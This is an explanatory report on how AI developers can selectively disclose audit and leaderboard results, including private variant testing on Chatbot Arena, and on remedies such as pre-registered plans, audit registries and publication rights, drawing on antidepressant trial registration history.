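# Pre-registered audit plans and public registries as remedies for selective disclosure of AI audits

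## What is selective disclosure of an AI audit, and what does it do to the evidence?

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds or uses it, by an outside party called the auditor. The auditor may check whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than men, or whether a chatbot gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack. The company under examination, called the auditee, often commissions the audit, grants the access it requires, and decides afterwards how much of the result anyone else will see. Selective disclosure occurs when the auditee publishes the favourable audits, measures or passages and withholds the others. This can give readers a false picture of the system even if every published sentence is true.

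When many companies disclose audits selectively, they distort the published evidence as a whole, not just their individual reports. Researchers call this distortion publication bias. Favourable results are more likely to be published, so the published record looks better than the facts. Drug trials are a familiar example. In *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues argue that AI developers have the same reasons as drug companies to show good results and hide bad ones.

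The remedies proposed for AI audits bind the auditee before the results are known, because a company that has already seen a good result will agree to almost any rule about publishing it. An audit plan fixes the audit's questions, the version of the system, the tests, the measures, the thresholds and the analysis. Pre-registration means lodging a dated copy of the plan with a third party before anyone knows the results. An audit registry is a public list that gains an entry when an audit begins and receives the results when it ends. A publication right is a contract term that lets the auditor publish its findings without the auditee's approval. A rule requiring publication of the full report prevents the auditee from choosing which passages to release.

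### Who pays, and who controls the report

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a methodical examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, meant to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Its definition for audits of the most capable AI systems is stricter and requires deep access to non-public information. According to the paper, no established practice of such audits exists yet, and it calls most current work "third-party assessment". *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for any formalised evaluation of a model. The broader definition is more useful for discussing selective disclosure, because a company can withhold the results of a week of adversarial testing as easily as those of a certified audit. Under this definition,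 auditors include METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for their developers, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and firms that check hiring software for bias.

According to Brundage and colleagues, philanthropy and payments from developers generally fund the organisations that assess advanced AI. Government institutes use public funds. Developers have influence through access as well as payment. An evaluator that wants to test the next model needs the developer's goodwill, even if a foundation funds its work. Brundage and colleagues see this as an implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that might jeopardise that access.

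The contract determines who controls the report. Developers and evaluators almost always negotiate these contracts one by one and keep them confidential, and Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders rarely see the terms on scope, access or publication. The findings reach the public mainly through the developer's own system card, the document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities and risks. Some cards name the outside evaluator, while others mention one only in general terms. Readers usually cannot tell how the relationship began. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by third parties, on how fully each covered nine matters. Scores ranged from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The selection and payment of the auditors scored lowest, with an average of 0.15 and a zero in 17 of the 20 reports.

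### The forms it takes

The simplest form of selective disclosure is to withhold the whole audit. The auditor delivers a report, and the auditee dislikes it and doesn't publish it. The public often didn't know the audit was under way, so nobody asks what happened to it.

A company with more money or patience can commission several audits, either all at once or one after another until it gets a good result, and publish only one. Brundage and colleagues worry about a related practice, in which the company shops for a favourable auditor before any testing begins, and they want standard contract terms partly to prevent it. Commissioning several audits leaves unfavourable reports unpublished, whereas choosing a lenient auditor in advance may mean that no unfavourable report is ever written.

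In some exercises, evaluators run the same tests on several companies' models and publish a joint report. If the terms let a company withdraw quietly before the report comes out, readers see only the companies that stayed, which will tend to be the ones that liked their results. METR has offered developers this option.

An auditee can also publish an audit but choose which results to include. According to Carro and colleagues, a developer may report only the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on which its system does well, compare it only with weaker rivals, or choose the metric that makes it look best. They looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very limited information on whether the companies had run other benchmarks and left them out. Reporting different measures from those in the audit plan without disclosing the change is called outcome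 switching, and nobody can detect it if there is no plan.

A subtler method is to choose the pass mark after seeing the score, which lets a company always report a pass without hiding any numbers. For example, a model that refuses 96% of dangerous requests in an audit would fail if the pass mark were 99% but pass if it were 95%. Companies currently have plenty of room to do this because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, the criteria for passing an evaluation are often implicit.

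Finally, the company may publish only a summary. Summaries have honest uses, because a full account of a model's weaknesses can help attackers or expose trade secrets, and Brundage and colleagues would accept a public summary if the auditor attests that it is fair. The trouble arises when the auditee alone writes it. (A company may also hide things from the auditor during the audit. That is a problem of access, and a rule about publication does little to cure it.)

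### Five audits, one certificate

A small calculation illustrates how much a hidden audit matters to someone who reads only the published one. Suppose there are 200,000 systems, half of them good and half bad. A good system passes an audit with probability 0.9, and a bad one with probability 0.2.

Suppose first that each system undergoes one audit and everybody knows it. Then 90,000 good systems and 20,000 bad ones pass, so 82% of the 110,000 passes come from good systems. A good system is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely to pass as a bad one, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, a pass moves the odds that a system is good from 1:1 to 4.5:1.

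Now suppose each company secretly commissions five audits and publishes one pass if it gets any. A good system fails all five with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so 99,999 of the good systems have a pass to publish. A bad system fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.328, so 67,232 of the bad systems have one too. Good systems now account for 99,999 of the 167,231 published passes, or about 60%, but a reader who assumes each published audit was the only one still believes the figure is 82%. With ten secret audits per company, the true figure drops to 53%. It approaches the reader's starting estimate of 50% as the number of audits grows, because a pass that nearly every system can get provides almost no information.

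In the third case, readers see all five results, and exactly one is a pass. The pass could be any of the five, so the probability of this outcome is 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00045 for a good system and 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 for a bad one. With 100,000 systems of each kind, that gives 45 good systems and 40,960 bad ones, so only about 0.1% of these 41,005 systems are good. The certificate on the company's website would look the same in all three cases.

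A company can publish an occasional failure and still give strong evidence that its system is good. On the same assumptions, a system with four published passes and one published failure has about a 98% probability of being good, compared with 82% for a system with a single pass from a single audit. A company with a good system therefore usually gains by publishing every result. It also loses when other companies hide their failures. If half of all companies run one audit, half secretly run five and publish only a pass, and readers cannot tell them apart, a published pass implies only about a 69% probability that the system is good, even for companies that ran one audit.

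This calculation assumes that the audits are independent given the system's quality, so a bad system that passes one audit is no more likely to pass the next. Real auditors often use the same public benchmarks, and a bad system that does well on a benchmark once will do well on it again. In the extreme case, five audits always agree and provide only as much evidence as one. A published pass then means an 82% chance that the system is good, and a record of one pass in five cannot occur. With partial overlap, the chance is between 60% and 82%. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same throughout. If the company repairs it after each failure, the fifth audit examines a different system, and a late pass may be good evidence about the repaired system, though readers would still want to know about the repairs.

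A lenient auditor does comparable harm without secret repeats. If the company finds one who passes bad systems six times in ten, a single pass again means a 60% chance that the system is good. The arithmetic for five audits also applies to measures within one audit. A bad system with a 0.2 chance of passing each of ten separate measures will pass two on average, which is enough for a favourable summary.

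### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-measured case of selective disclosure in AI concerns a leaderboard, which is less rigorous than an audit but raised the same choice about what to publish. Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, shows visitors two anonymous answers to a prompt and asks them to pick the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, and the resulting ranking is highly influential in the press and the industry.

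Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some providers had entered many variants of an unreleased model under anonymous labels and could choose the best performer for the public board. In the first three months of 2025, just before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private variants on the main board, or 43 including the separate board for images. Google had ten, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. Private testing was common, as LMArena's operators counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models in *Celebrating Community Impact*.

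The statistical argument resembles the five-audit calculation, with scores in place of passes. A variant's measured score is its true quality plus an error, because only a limited number of people have voted. If a provider picks the highest of several measured scores, its expected value is greater than that of any one score, because the choice favours variants with lucky errors. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. They report in their running text that testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, but in the box of findings at the head of the same section they give an inconsistent figure of about 100 points for only ten variants. In another of their simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one whose provider had submitted a single model.

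They also tried it on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different labels. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that the study grew out of their experience as entrants.

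The operators disputed much of it. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they objected that the simulation drew its scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked arbitrarily, and that this width determined the result. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in. They also said that any provider could test privately under a policy that had been public since March 2024, and that the scores of the two copies of one model lay within each other's margins of error. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, contains what is probably the best objection. A provider with many variants may pick one that is truly better or one that was merely lucky, and the simulation doesn't distinguish between these cases, even though helping a provider find its best model is part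 of a benchmark's job.

That objection is fair, and it counts against the larger figures. The point about margins of error is much weaker, because a provider exploits random error when it picks the top score. The margins on the two copies were roughly 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the luckiest of 27 identical models would be expected to score about 20 points above its true level. More votes reduce the effect, so the operators' lower figure for a well-tested model is also credible. A commissioned audit doesn't keep collecting votes. Brundage and colleagues describe current AI assessments as one-off snapshots, so a lucky result stays on the record until somebody pays for another audit.

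Meta's public entry raised a separate problem because the model on the board was not the one people could download. In an April 2025 statement that Willison (2025) quoted, the board's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version was customised to suit human preferences. They added the downloadable version to the board and promised to update their policies.

Singh and colleagues had asked for a stricter rule under which every score, including those of private variants, would be published and could not be retracted. The operators did not adopt it. They first promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. Under Arena's policy dated April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the mark applies to any model tested anonymously before its release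 and stays until enough fresh votes come in. The operators also will not stop a test of a public model once it has begun, and they release the score at the end.

The later policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets a provider test several variants of an unreleased model, receive the results privately, and withdraw a variant before its rating settles. Neither version of the policy requires anyone to publish the number of variants or the scores of those that lost. The fresh votes address luck in the winning score, but readers still cannot learn how many attempts came before it.

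### Why nobody has counted the shelved audits

Singh and colleagues could count private variants because the variants competed under anonymous labels on a public website. They collected a sample of those contests and worked out which company was behind each label. A commissioned audit leaves no comparable trace. The contract is confidential, including the clause on who may publish, and sometimes the auditor's name is too. If no report appears, outsiders can't tell whether the company never commissioned an audit, has one in progress, saw no reason to publish a clean report, or withheld a damning one.

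Even a legal duty to publish does not rule out selective disclosure. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and post the report. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers checked had posted one. The other 373 are hard to classify, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers reasoned that employers were more likely to post favourable audits and withhold those that showed bias. They had other research suggesting that many hiring tools fail to meet the federal employment regulator's threshold, and they noted that a company's lawyers may consider a missing audit less risky than an incriminating one. This reasoning is plausible, but it is an inference from incentives and does not show how many audits were withheld.

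It is therefore unknown how often commissioned AI audits are suppressed. Suppression could be rare. There is no list of the audits that began, so no one can compare that list with the reports that came out.

### Matching the remedies to the problem

A registry could supply that list if it records each audit at the start. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposes a database that would register every audit report and make a summary available to the public or to vetted applicants, to avoid the bias from pre-publication review and secrecy agreements. A database of finished reports would still miss an audit that the auditee cancelled halfway. An entry with only a title and a date would not show whether measures were dropped or the pass mark was moved, so outsiders also need the audit plan. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors specify their questions, metrics and criteria for success before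 the results are known, and Carro and colleagues build their protocol around the same step.

A publication right allows an auditor who knows what happened to disclose it. But the auditor is not required to do so, and one who hopes for further access may prefer to stay silent. The full report helps only with audits that the public already knows took place.

| Remedy | Can block or expose | Leaves open |
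|---|---|---|
| Registered audit plan | Dropping measures; moving the pass mark | Shelving the audit, unless the registration is public; publishing only a summary |
| Audit registry with an entry at the start | Shelving an audit; publishing one of several; leaving a joint exercise | Dropping measures and moving the pass mark, unless the entry includes the plan |
| Publication right for the auditor | Shelving an audit; dropping measures; publishing only a summary; leaving a joint exercise | Publishing one of several, unless every auditor has the right and uses it |
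| Full report | Dropping measures; publishing only a summary | Shelving an audit; publishing one of several; moving the pass mark, unless the report records the original one |

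## What did unpublished trials do to medicine, and what did registration require?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale, kept files on the trials that manufacturers had run to win approval for their antidepressants, a kind of record that AI audits lack. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared those files with the medical journals.

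The researchers studied 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. FDA files described 74 trials that compared these drugs with a placebo (a dummy pill) in 12,564 adults. For each trial, the researchers recorded the FDA's verdict, which depended on the primary outcome, the measure that the company had named in advance as the test of success. They then searched databases and review articles for a journal article about the trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer, by certified letter as a last resort.

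The FDA judged 38 trials favourable and 24 unfavourable. The researchers classed the other 12 as questionable, for instance because the drug missed its primary outcome but did well on several secondary ones.

| FDA's verdict | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as favourable, contrary to the FDA | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable (12 trials) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
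| Unfavourable (24 trials) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all 51 articles would have counted 48 successful trials (94%), whereas the FDA counted 38 of 74 (51%). The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so size doesn't explain why they went unpublished. The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA are a clear case of outcome switching. Nine omitted the primary outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favorable result.

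### How much better the drugs looked

Turner and colleagues also measured how well the drugs worked, using a standard effect size. This is the difference between the average results on drug and placebo, divided by the spread of results among patients. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. If results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means that the average patient on the drug does better than about 62% of patients on placebo, compared with about 66% for an effect of 0.41.

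This inflation had two sources. According to the paper, the FDA's data for the published trials alone gave an effect of 0.37. Leaving out the unpublished trials, whose average effect was 0.15, raised the apparent effect from 0.31 to 0.37. Differences between what the articles reported and what the FDA had on file for the same trials raised it further, to 0.41. A public list of trials would have exposed the first and larger part, but only someone who also had the original plans and results could have found the second.

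The journals overstated some drugs' effects much more than others', which matters to a doctor choosing among them. In the FDA's data, fluoxetine (Prozac), sertraline (Zoloft) and nefazodone (Serzone) all had an effect size of 0.26. In the journals, the effect sizes were 0.29 for fluoxetine, 0.42 for sertraline and 0.44 for nefazodone. A careful reader of the journals would have ranked fluoxetine last of the three, largely because the journals reported its trials more accurately.

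Turner and colleagues warned that the inflated figures could also spoil later research. A researcher who plans a trial around the published effect of 0.41 would enrol about 94 patients per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the true effect is 0.31, that chance falls to about 57%, and the trial would need about 164 patients per group to bring it back to 80%. If the trial fails, its sponsor has another unfavourable result to publish or withhold.

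Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers pooled all its trials. The researchers could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them, and they probably counted as unpublished some trials that had appeared only in articles covering several trials at once. The first doubt hardly arises with a commissioned AI audit, because the auditee can release it without a journal's acceptance.

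### Why it took the regulator's files

The FDA had the records needed to check the trial results published in journals. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in support of an application and state beforehand exactly how it will collect and analyse the data. When it applies for approval, it must report the results using those methods and submit the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians reanalyse.

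The published articles alone would probably not have revealed the problem. Researchers often look for publication bias with a funnel plot, which graphs each trial's result against its precision. A gap on one side suggests that unfavourable trials are missing. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* describes this check on the published trials of the same 12 drugs. The plots looked symmetrical for every drug, even bupropion, which had no published results for 67% of its trials. The drugs had an average of about four published trials each, too few to show a gap clearly. Most AI systems have fewer published audits than that, so statistical checks are unlikely to replace a registry.

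The FDA's files were of little use to doctors at the time. The agency had put its reviews of the four newer drugs online, but Turner's team had to get those of the eight older drugs on paper, from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. Four years earlier, Turner (2004), a former FDA reviewer of psychiatric drugs, had pointed out in *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database* that the registry that reformers wanted already existed inside the agency. However, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Create Web Site To List Results of All Clinical Trials*, the FDA generally needed a manufacturer's consent to release all of a drug's trial results, because the law treated them as the company's property. A regulator could therefore make a sound decision using all the evidence while doctors prescribed the drug having seen only some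 of it.

### Paroxetine and the New York suit

Selective publication exaggerated how well effective drugs worked in adults, and it may have concealed that some drugs did more harm than good in children and adolescents. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a review of trials that tested SSRIs, the most common family of antidepressants, on childhood depression. In the published data, some SSRIs appeared to have a favourable balance of benefit and risk. When the reviewers added the unpublished data, the balance looked potentially unfavourable for every SSRI they examined except fluoxetine.

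One of these drugs was paroxetine, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. The FDA had approved it for depression in adults only, but American doctors may prescribe an approved drug to other patients. They wrote nearly 900,000 Paxil prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002, according to Psychiatric News' *Drug Maker Charged With Fraud Over Paxil Marketing* (2004).

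In June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, the New York Attorney General, sued the company for "repeated and persistent fraud". Spitzer alleged that it had run five trials of the drug's efficacy in young people and published only one. PBS (2004) reported that the other four had failed to show that the drug worked and suggested a possible increase in suicidal thinking and acts. The suit cited a 1998 internal document about managing the release of data to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact". It also alleged that the company had told its sales representatives that the drug had "remarkable" efficacy and safety in depressed adolescents.

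GlaxoSmithKline denied the charges. It said that the 1998 document did not reflect its position, that regulators worldwide had received all the paediatric studies, and that it had publicly communicated data from them all. Giving the studies to regulators would not have answered Spitzer's complaint that doctors had seen only the favourable results.

Even the published trial, known as Study 329, was unreliable. The 2001 article presented paroxetine as safe and effective for adolescents. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System* recounts how other researchers later obtained the original case forms for 34% of the 275 participants. They found harms under misleading labels, such as suicidal behaviour recorded as "mood lability", and concluded that the trial had shown neither efficacy nor safety. A rule requiring only that the company publish all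 five trials would not have corrected this article. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, still found the evidence for this age group sparse and hard to interpret, partly because of reporting problems in influential trials.

The company settled in August 2004 for $2.5 million (Dyer, 2004, *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register*) and admitted no violation. In the *Assurance of Discontinuance* it signed with New York, it agreed to post online a summary of every study it had sponsored that ended after December 27, 2000. For drugs already on the market, each new summary was due within ten months of the study's completion, or within eight if no journal had accepted an article or if the journal that accepted it didn't object. For new drugs, the ten months began when the drug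 first went on sale. The company's chief legal officer had to certify compliance every year for ten years, and the Attorney General could demand documents at random.

In 2013, researchers downloaded 371 summaries of paroxetine studies from this register for *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*. They saw no reason to worry about publication bias because they thought the settlement covered every trial of the company's drugs. But it covered studies that ended before the cut-off date only if they were material to a doctor's judgement and concerned a drug that the company actively promoted. The company had to make that assessment itself. The settlement also bound only one manufacturer, which had to report studies after they ended but did not have to announce them at the start.

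### The journal editors require registration

The duty to announce trials came from medical journals. The United States had set up a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, under a 1997 law, but a study cited in Turner's 2004 article found only 48% of 127 industry-sponsored cancer trials that should have been on it. In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose 11 member journals included *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced a registration rule in *Clinical Trial Registration*. Its members would not consider an article about a trial unless the researchers had entered the trial in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolment after July 1, 2005, and trials already under way had until September 13 of that year to register.

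The editors accepted any registry that was free to read, searchable, open to all registrants, and run by a non-profit body with a way to check entries. At the time, ClinicalTrials.gov was the only one they knew of that qualified. They expected companies to object that registration would cause delays and reveal their plans to competitors, and answered that greater public confidence in research would outweigh these drawbacks.

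Journals' refusal to publish unregistered trials influences even companies that would want to hide a failed trial, because they must register before the first patient enrols. At that point, a company doesn't know how the trial will turn out, and it wants to be able to publish a success in a leading journal. It must register to keep that option, and the entry remains if the trial fails. The refusal doesn't influence companies that never meant to publish in a journal, and most companies that commission AI audits are in that position.

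The editors did not require registration for early studies of toxicity or of how the body processes a drug. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) added a middle category for trials meant to explore the biology of a disease or to prepare for larger studies. The editors feared that requiring registration of these trials might slow innovation, so for two years each editor would decide case by case, and researchers would have to justify not having registered.

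In the same update, the editors said they would treat missing or uninformative fields as a failure to register, because some companies had entered "investigational drug" as the drug's name although US law required the name itself. The editors also adopted a list of 20 items drawn up under the World Health Organization (WHO). According to *Registering transparency*, a history of the WHO's registry platform, the paroxetine suit and the editors' rule were the two events that led the WHO to build it.

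### Lawmakers add a duty to report results

The editors' rule made a trial's existence public, but a company could still register a trial and never report the results. Legislators addressed both registration and reporting, and backed them with different sanctions.

In the United States, Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 covers most controlled trials of drugs and medical devices after the earliest phase. The sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. It must also post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome. The government can fine a sponsor up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 for each day a violation continues after a 30-day correction period. Inflation adjustments have since raised these amounts. Federal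 agencies can also withhold grant money.

The Act left open whether sponsors had to report trials of products that the FDA had not approved. This was a serious gap, since a drug that fails its trials may never win approval. A federal rule that took effect in January 2017 closed this gap for trials completed from then on. A company still seeking approval can certify that it needs a delay, generally of up to two years. The rule also requires sponsors to post the full protocol and statistical analysis plan with the results.

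The 21-day allowance is more lenient than the journals' deadline. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* notes that the editors want registration before enrolment begins, so a sponsor that registers on the twentieth day obeys the law but cannot publish in those journals. Three weeks matter little in a drug trial that follows patients for months. But an automated test of a language model can finish in an afternoon, so the same allowance would let a company see the result before registering the test.

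European companies had fewer duties at first. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Editors reiterate trial registration call* (May 2005) reported that European rules did not generally require companies to disclose a trial's results, or even that it had taken place. The European Union kept a database of drug trials, but the public could not consult it until a register opened in 2011, and sponsors began posting results there in 2014 under European Commission guidance. The present law, Regulation 536/2014, has applied since January 31, 2022. Companies apply through an EU portal for permission to run a trial, and the application also creates the public entry, so a company cannot get permission without registering. Within a year of the trial's end, the sponsor must submit a summary of the results, whatever they are, and a second summary for lay readers. Each member state sets its own penalties.

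### What an entry contains, and when it is due

The WHO's 20 items describe the trial as its sponsor plans it. The last two rows of this table list what US law also requires after the trial ends.

| Part of the entry | What it records | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Trial number, registration date, other identifiers, short and scientific titles | Before the first enrolment (journal editors); within 21 days after it (US law) |
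| Responsibility | Funders, sponsors, contacts for the public and for researchers, ethics approval | Same |
| Design | Condition, treatments and their duration, who may take part, type of study, target number of participants | Same |
| Outcomes | Primary outcome and key secondary outcomes, each with its time of measurement | Same |
| Progress | Expected start date, recruitment status | Same; then updates, within 30 days for a change in recruitment status (US law) |
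| Results | Flow of participants, their characteristics at the start, outcomes, statistical tests, harms | Within one year of the primary completion date, unless the sponsor certifies a delay |
| Plan documents | Full protocol and statistical analysis plan | With the results, for trials completed since January 2017 |

The time of measurement matters because a sponsor that registers only "blood pressure" can measure it at three, six and twelve months and report whichever result looks best. Registering "blood pressure at 12 months", the example in the editors' update, prevents this.

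The 20 items on the WHO's list do not include the method of analysis or the result that would count as success. Trials can partly do without a stated criterion for success because medicine has a customary standard of statistical significance. AI audits have no comparable standard, so if a registry copied the WHO's list, a company could decide what counts as passing after seeing the results.

Medical journals have already extended the editors' rule to some uses of AI. *NEJM AI*, a journal from the publisher of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced its policy in a 2024 editorial quoted in Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup* (2024). If a trial uses an AI intervention to answer a clinical question and starts enrolling patients after January 1, 2025, the journal will consider it only if the researchers have registered it in a database that meets the WHO's specification or feeds the WHO's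 platform. A hospital that tests an AI diagnostic tool on its patients would have to register the trial before publishing there. The policy does not apply when a developer hires an outside firm to test whether its chatbot helps with cyberattacks, because the firm enrolls no patients.

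## Did registration and compulsory reporting work in medicine?

Registration seems to have made it harder to hide a failed trial or to change its aims after the fact. Most of the evidence comes from comparing earlier trials with later ones, and other things besides the rules changed in between. The legal duty to post results probably increased reporting too. But in 2026 the FDA found no results for more than a quarter of the trials that the American law very likely covers, and it had never fined anyone for failing to post them.

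### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, in ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing the results.

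Because a registry entry names the primary outcome, registration may have stopped researchers from presenting a different outcome as the main result when the primary one was disappointing. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%), depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. That is close to the 57% success rate of the earlier period.

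Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later treatments did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% of the later trials used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which one would expect to make favourable results more common. A shortage of promising new drugs doesn't fit well either, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied. Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Routine heart care kept improving, which left less for any added treatment to achieve. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin conclude that their study cannot establish a cause.

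Their list of trials shows that a change in the outcomes measured doesn't explain the drop in successes. The primary outcome was something like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can often change without preventing illness, in 16 of the earlier trials but only four of the later ones. Among the trials that counted deaths, strokes and similar events, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

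The dates fit less well with the case for registration. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. Only one of those 18 found a benefit. Registration may have stopped their researchers from changing the primary outcome at the end, but most of these trials were probably designed before the registry existed, so closer supervision by the NHLBI may be part of the explanation.

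### Newer antidepressants

In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison of FDA files with journal articles, this time for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The files described 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and the FDA judged 15 of the trials positive. Journals had published all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) appeared in articles that agreed with the FDA, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The 11% is 4 of 37 trials in the 2022 paper. The 2008 figures give 3 of 36, or 8%.)

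The journals also exaggerated the drugs' effects less than before. The average effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the articles, an inflation of 0.05, half that for the older drugs. The inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had unambiguously approved. But the FDA approves the doses that did well, so this calculation leaves out many of the results a company would most like to hide.

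Of the eight trials that were not honestly published, six had no article. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a joint article that combined their data. That article did not use the planned method for handling patients who dropped out, and it reported a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the FDA's figures, the benefit was not significant. The article did include each trial's non-significant result, but not until the fifth page of its results section.

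Turner and colleagues list a registry number for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 reached a journal in some form. The six unpublished trials were all among the eight without a number. Among the 15 trials that the FDA did not judge positive, articles accurately reported six of the eight registered ones but only one of the seven unregistered ones. One would expect this pattern if registration works, but five of the seven unregistered trials tested a single drug, vilazodone, so that drug's history may explain the pattern as much as registration does.

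Turner and colleagues think it is reasonable to credit the new rules with a major role in the improvement. They add that lawsuits and critical research about antidepressants might have produced much of it anyway.

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* found a sharper change among other drugs for the brain and nervous system. It compared 101 trials that the 2007 American law did not cover with 41 that it did. Registration rose from 64% to 100%, and the share with results on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 10% to 100%. Of the 29 trials without a positive result that the law did not cover, 10 went unpublished and another seven were described in misleading articles. Of the six such trials that it did cover, all were published, one in a misleading article.

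Six trials are too few to support much confidence. Turner and colleagues point out that studies of this kind cover only "pivotal" trials, a label often given to trials after they have succeeded. These trials also supported applications for approval, so their sponsors had an unusually strong reason to satisfy the FDA.

### Journals that accept a study before its results exist

Some journals go further than registration and offer registered reports. Before anyone knows the results, reviewers examine the study's plan and the journal decides whether to publish the study. The researchers then have much less reason to hide a failure or search the data for a success.

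*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% figure is too high to be a fair record of what psychologists found. Researchers often plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Even if every study met that target and every hypothesis were true, only 80% of the results would be positive.

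The 44% is harder to interpret. Researchers choose the format, and they may choose it for risky hypotheses or to repeat studies they already doubt. Those hypotheses would then have failed more often in ordinary papers too, if anyone had published the results. Scheel calls a reduction in publication bias and false positives a plausible factor in the difference, and a comparison of this kind can't support a much stronger conclusion.

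Turner and colleagues want medicine to adopt the format. More than 300 journals across fields offered it by 2021, but major medical journals were slow to take it up. AI audits seldom go to journals, so the nearest equivalent would be a contract, signed before testing begins, that commits the parties to publication.

### Outcome switching in leading journals

A registry entry can expose outcome switching only if somebody compares it with the published article. In the COMPare project, researchers at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine did this for every trial published in five leading medical journals from October 2015 to January 2016. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a standard for reporting trials. When the researchers found a misreported trial, they sent the journal a correction letter. They also followed the replies from editors and authors to learn why misreporting persisted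 despite the journals' public commitments (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, *COMPare*, 2019).

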